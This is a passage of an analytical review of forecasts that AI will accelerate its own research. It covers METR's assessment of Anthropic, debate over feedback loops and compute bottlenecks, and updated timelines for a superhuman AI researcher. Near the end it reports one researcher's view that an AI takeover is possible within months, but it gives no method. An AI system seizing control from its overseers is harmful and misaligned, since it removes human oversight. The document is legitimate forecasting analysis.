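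Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it also had to describe the threshold to investors. On 2 November, it told them that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day, it said that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not what it had observed from current ones. The last two statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

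It makes sense to allow a company to act on expectations, because benchmark trends lag behind the research that produces them and a company that waits for proof will act too late. In its 2 November filing, Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But a threshold met by forecast is weak evidence that progress has already doubled. Anthropic doesn't identify the future models in the filing, or say how much acceleration it expects from them or when. Cotra, reading the same policy alongside METR's assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold based on observed progress.

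### What the year says about the feedback loop

A doubled pace could come from a feedback loop that is about to run away or from one that will soon fade. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates the loop into stages and considers what the assessment shows about each.

The first stage is the effect of capability gains on the amount of research labour. Davidson now thinks this effect is much stronger than he had believed, because two years' worth of ECI progress seems to have produced a surprising amount of labour.

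Whether it is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each ECI point would have to raise the amount of research by about 15%, and that each had raised it by about 9%. AECI would have gained about 29 points in the past year at 1.9 times a pace of 15 points a year. If uplift rose from none to tenfold over those 29 points, and AECI points are worth the same as ECI points, each point increased labour by about 8%. If the whole rise happened in the second half of the year, each point gained in that half increased labour by about 17%. Whether the tenfold uplift meets the 15% threshold therefore depends on when it happened.

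The next question is whether extra labour adds much to research when compute for experiments is limited. Progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme bottleneck view, that labour hardly helps unless compute also grows faster. Davidson wrote in an earlier version of the post that the doubling ruled out such views. He was right to soften this claim in the later version, because even a bottleneck that capped software progress at four times its old pace would have allowed the two- to threefold increase in Cotra's calculation.

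The final link is how much capability a given amount of research produces, which is closest to Bostrom's recalcitrance. Davidson thinks some of the recent progress came from AI becoming easier to improve, so this link is also a bit stronger than he thought. Anyone who doubts that AI supplied much extra labour has to raise their estimate of this link further, unless hiring or compute for experiments also sped up. Doubt about uplift therefore isn't by itself evidence that returns are diminishing sharply.

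METR also looked for obstacles ahead and, according to Mowshowitz's summary, observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Davidson's version is narrower: METR saw no evidence of *significant* bottlenecks over the next twelve months and was not confident about this. Anthropic removed the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. The finding bears directly on Bostrom's view, but it doesn't show that returns to research are increasing, since progress can accelerate even while returns fall.

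Most importantly, we cannot learn from this year what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, because Anthropic's training compute kept growing throughout, even though its growth did not speed up. If many new algorithms become useful only at larger scales, as Gundlach and colleagues' work suggests, some of the software progress METR measured depended on that growth in compute. A doubling of pace would also not resolve Toby Ord's doubts about infinite growth, which concern how short the time between generations of models can become. A company could double its pace while each generation still took months to train.

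Davidson concludes that the evidence definitely points towards accelerating progress but is not overwhelming, and that "it could still go either way". He adds that automating AI research would make progress much faster even if the feedback loop proved too weak to sustain the acceleration.

### Forecasts before the assessment

Forecasters had considered this kind of acceleration well before METR's visit. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a small pilot study, asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) to estimate the chance of a threefold acceleration. They gave higher estimates when asked to assume that AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. Even then, the median was 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.

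Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people on day-long research tasks, because many already expected this by 2027. They also thought the growth of physical compute was unlikely to accelerate much, and that improvements made after the main training were the most likely to speed up. Their view of compute matches what METR found at Anthropic. The threefold acceleration the groups considered is at the top of the range METR would now find unsurprising.

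In May 2026, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave a much higher probability for a more demanding event: a 60% or greater chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement (Clark 2026, *Automating AI Research*). He said he had reached this view reluctantly from publicly available information.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, also written before METR's assessment, puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the same date at a little under 30%. The author raised this estimate from about 15%, mainly because AI had become so good at large software tasks that are easy to check. The author's and Clark's estimates for roughly the same event therefore differed by a factor of two.

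### The AI Futures Project's update

The most visible change in forecasts came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the group's new dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment. They focus on the arrival of what they call a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without AI.

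All of them now expect this in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, the member who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

METR's assessment was the largest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They used several methods to estimate a date from recent trends.

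| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 | Recent pace of progress |
| Extend staff reports of their own uplift | Mid-2028 | Self-reports |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | A graph from Anthropic |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each ECI point | July or December 2027 | December if self-reports are accurate, July if all the speed-up came in the past year |
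| Keep only the runs of their own model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 | METR's assessment |

The earliest date also needs the most caution. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be 1.7 times as fast by November. Keeping only the runs that reach 1.7 therefore selects a small group of unusually fast ones, which is correct if METR's figure is right but picks the wrong runs if that figure is too high.

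A surprising estimate with a wide error range should not completely replace an earlier one. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the true speed-up is at least 1.7. Suppose also that a measurement always detects a speed-up that high, but gives 1.7 by mistake in one in ten of the other cases. After a result of 1.7, the chance that the true speed-up is that high is still only 29%. This example leaves out the AI Futures Project's other evidence, and the surprising result may also mean that the model behind the 4% figure was wrong.

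Lifland and colleagues tested a version of this problem. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because growth had usually been slower in the remaining runs. They looked into why their model had not predicted the acceleration, but reached no firm conclusion.

### How independent the new forecasts are

Most of the forecasts made after 5 November use the same evidence, so they agree with one another more than the evidence alone would justify. Cotra, Davidson and the AI Futures Project all start from METR's public conclusions. None of them describes seeing the material that Anthropic removed, so their agreement cannot confirm METR's reading of it. Anthropic's statement about its threshold is not an outside check either, because Anthropic supplied METR's data.

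Some methods look independent but use other figures from the same company. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. The extrapolation uses Anthropic's automation data, as does one of the AI Futures Project's methods. Staff reports of a 12-fold uplift appear in both Cotra's argument and METR's assessment.

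The 2025 pilot study and the forecasts by Clark and Redwood Research predate METR's assessment. Their estimates range from below 20% to above 60%, though they concern different events. Earlier evidence could therefore support a wide range of views, and much of the recent convergence depends on that single assessment of one company.

Others also changed their minds in November. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and has called for a pause. Mowshowitz adds that many sceptics remain.

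In September, before METR published, Ramez Naam made a sceptic's case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). His comparison of real tasks with METR's time-horizon chart, mentioned earlier, is relevant to the new forecasts because AECI also measures well-specified tasks. To replace a research staff, AI would also have to decide which problems are worth studying and recognise when a promising result is misleading. If those skills improve more slowly than benchmark scores, people will remain a bottleneck for longer than the forecasts for 2027 allow.
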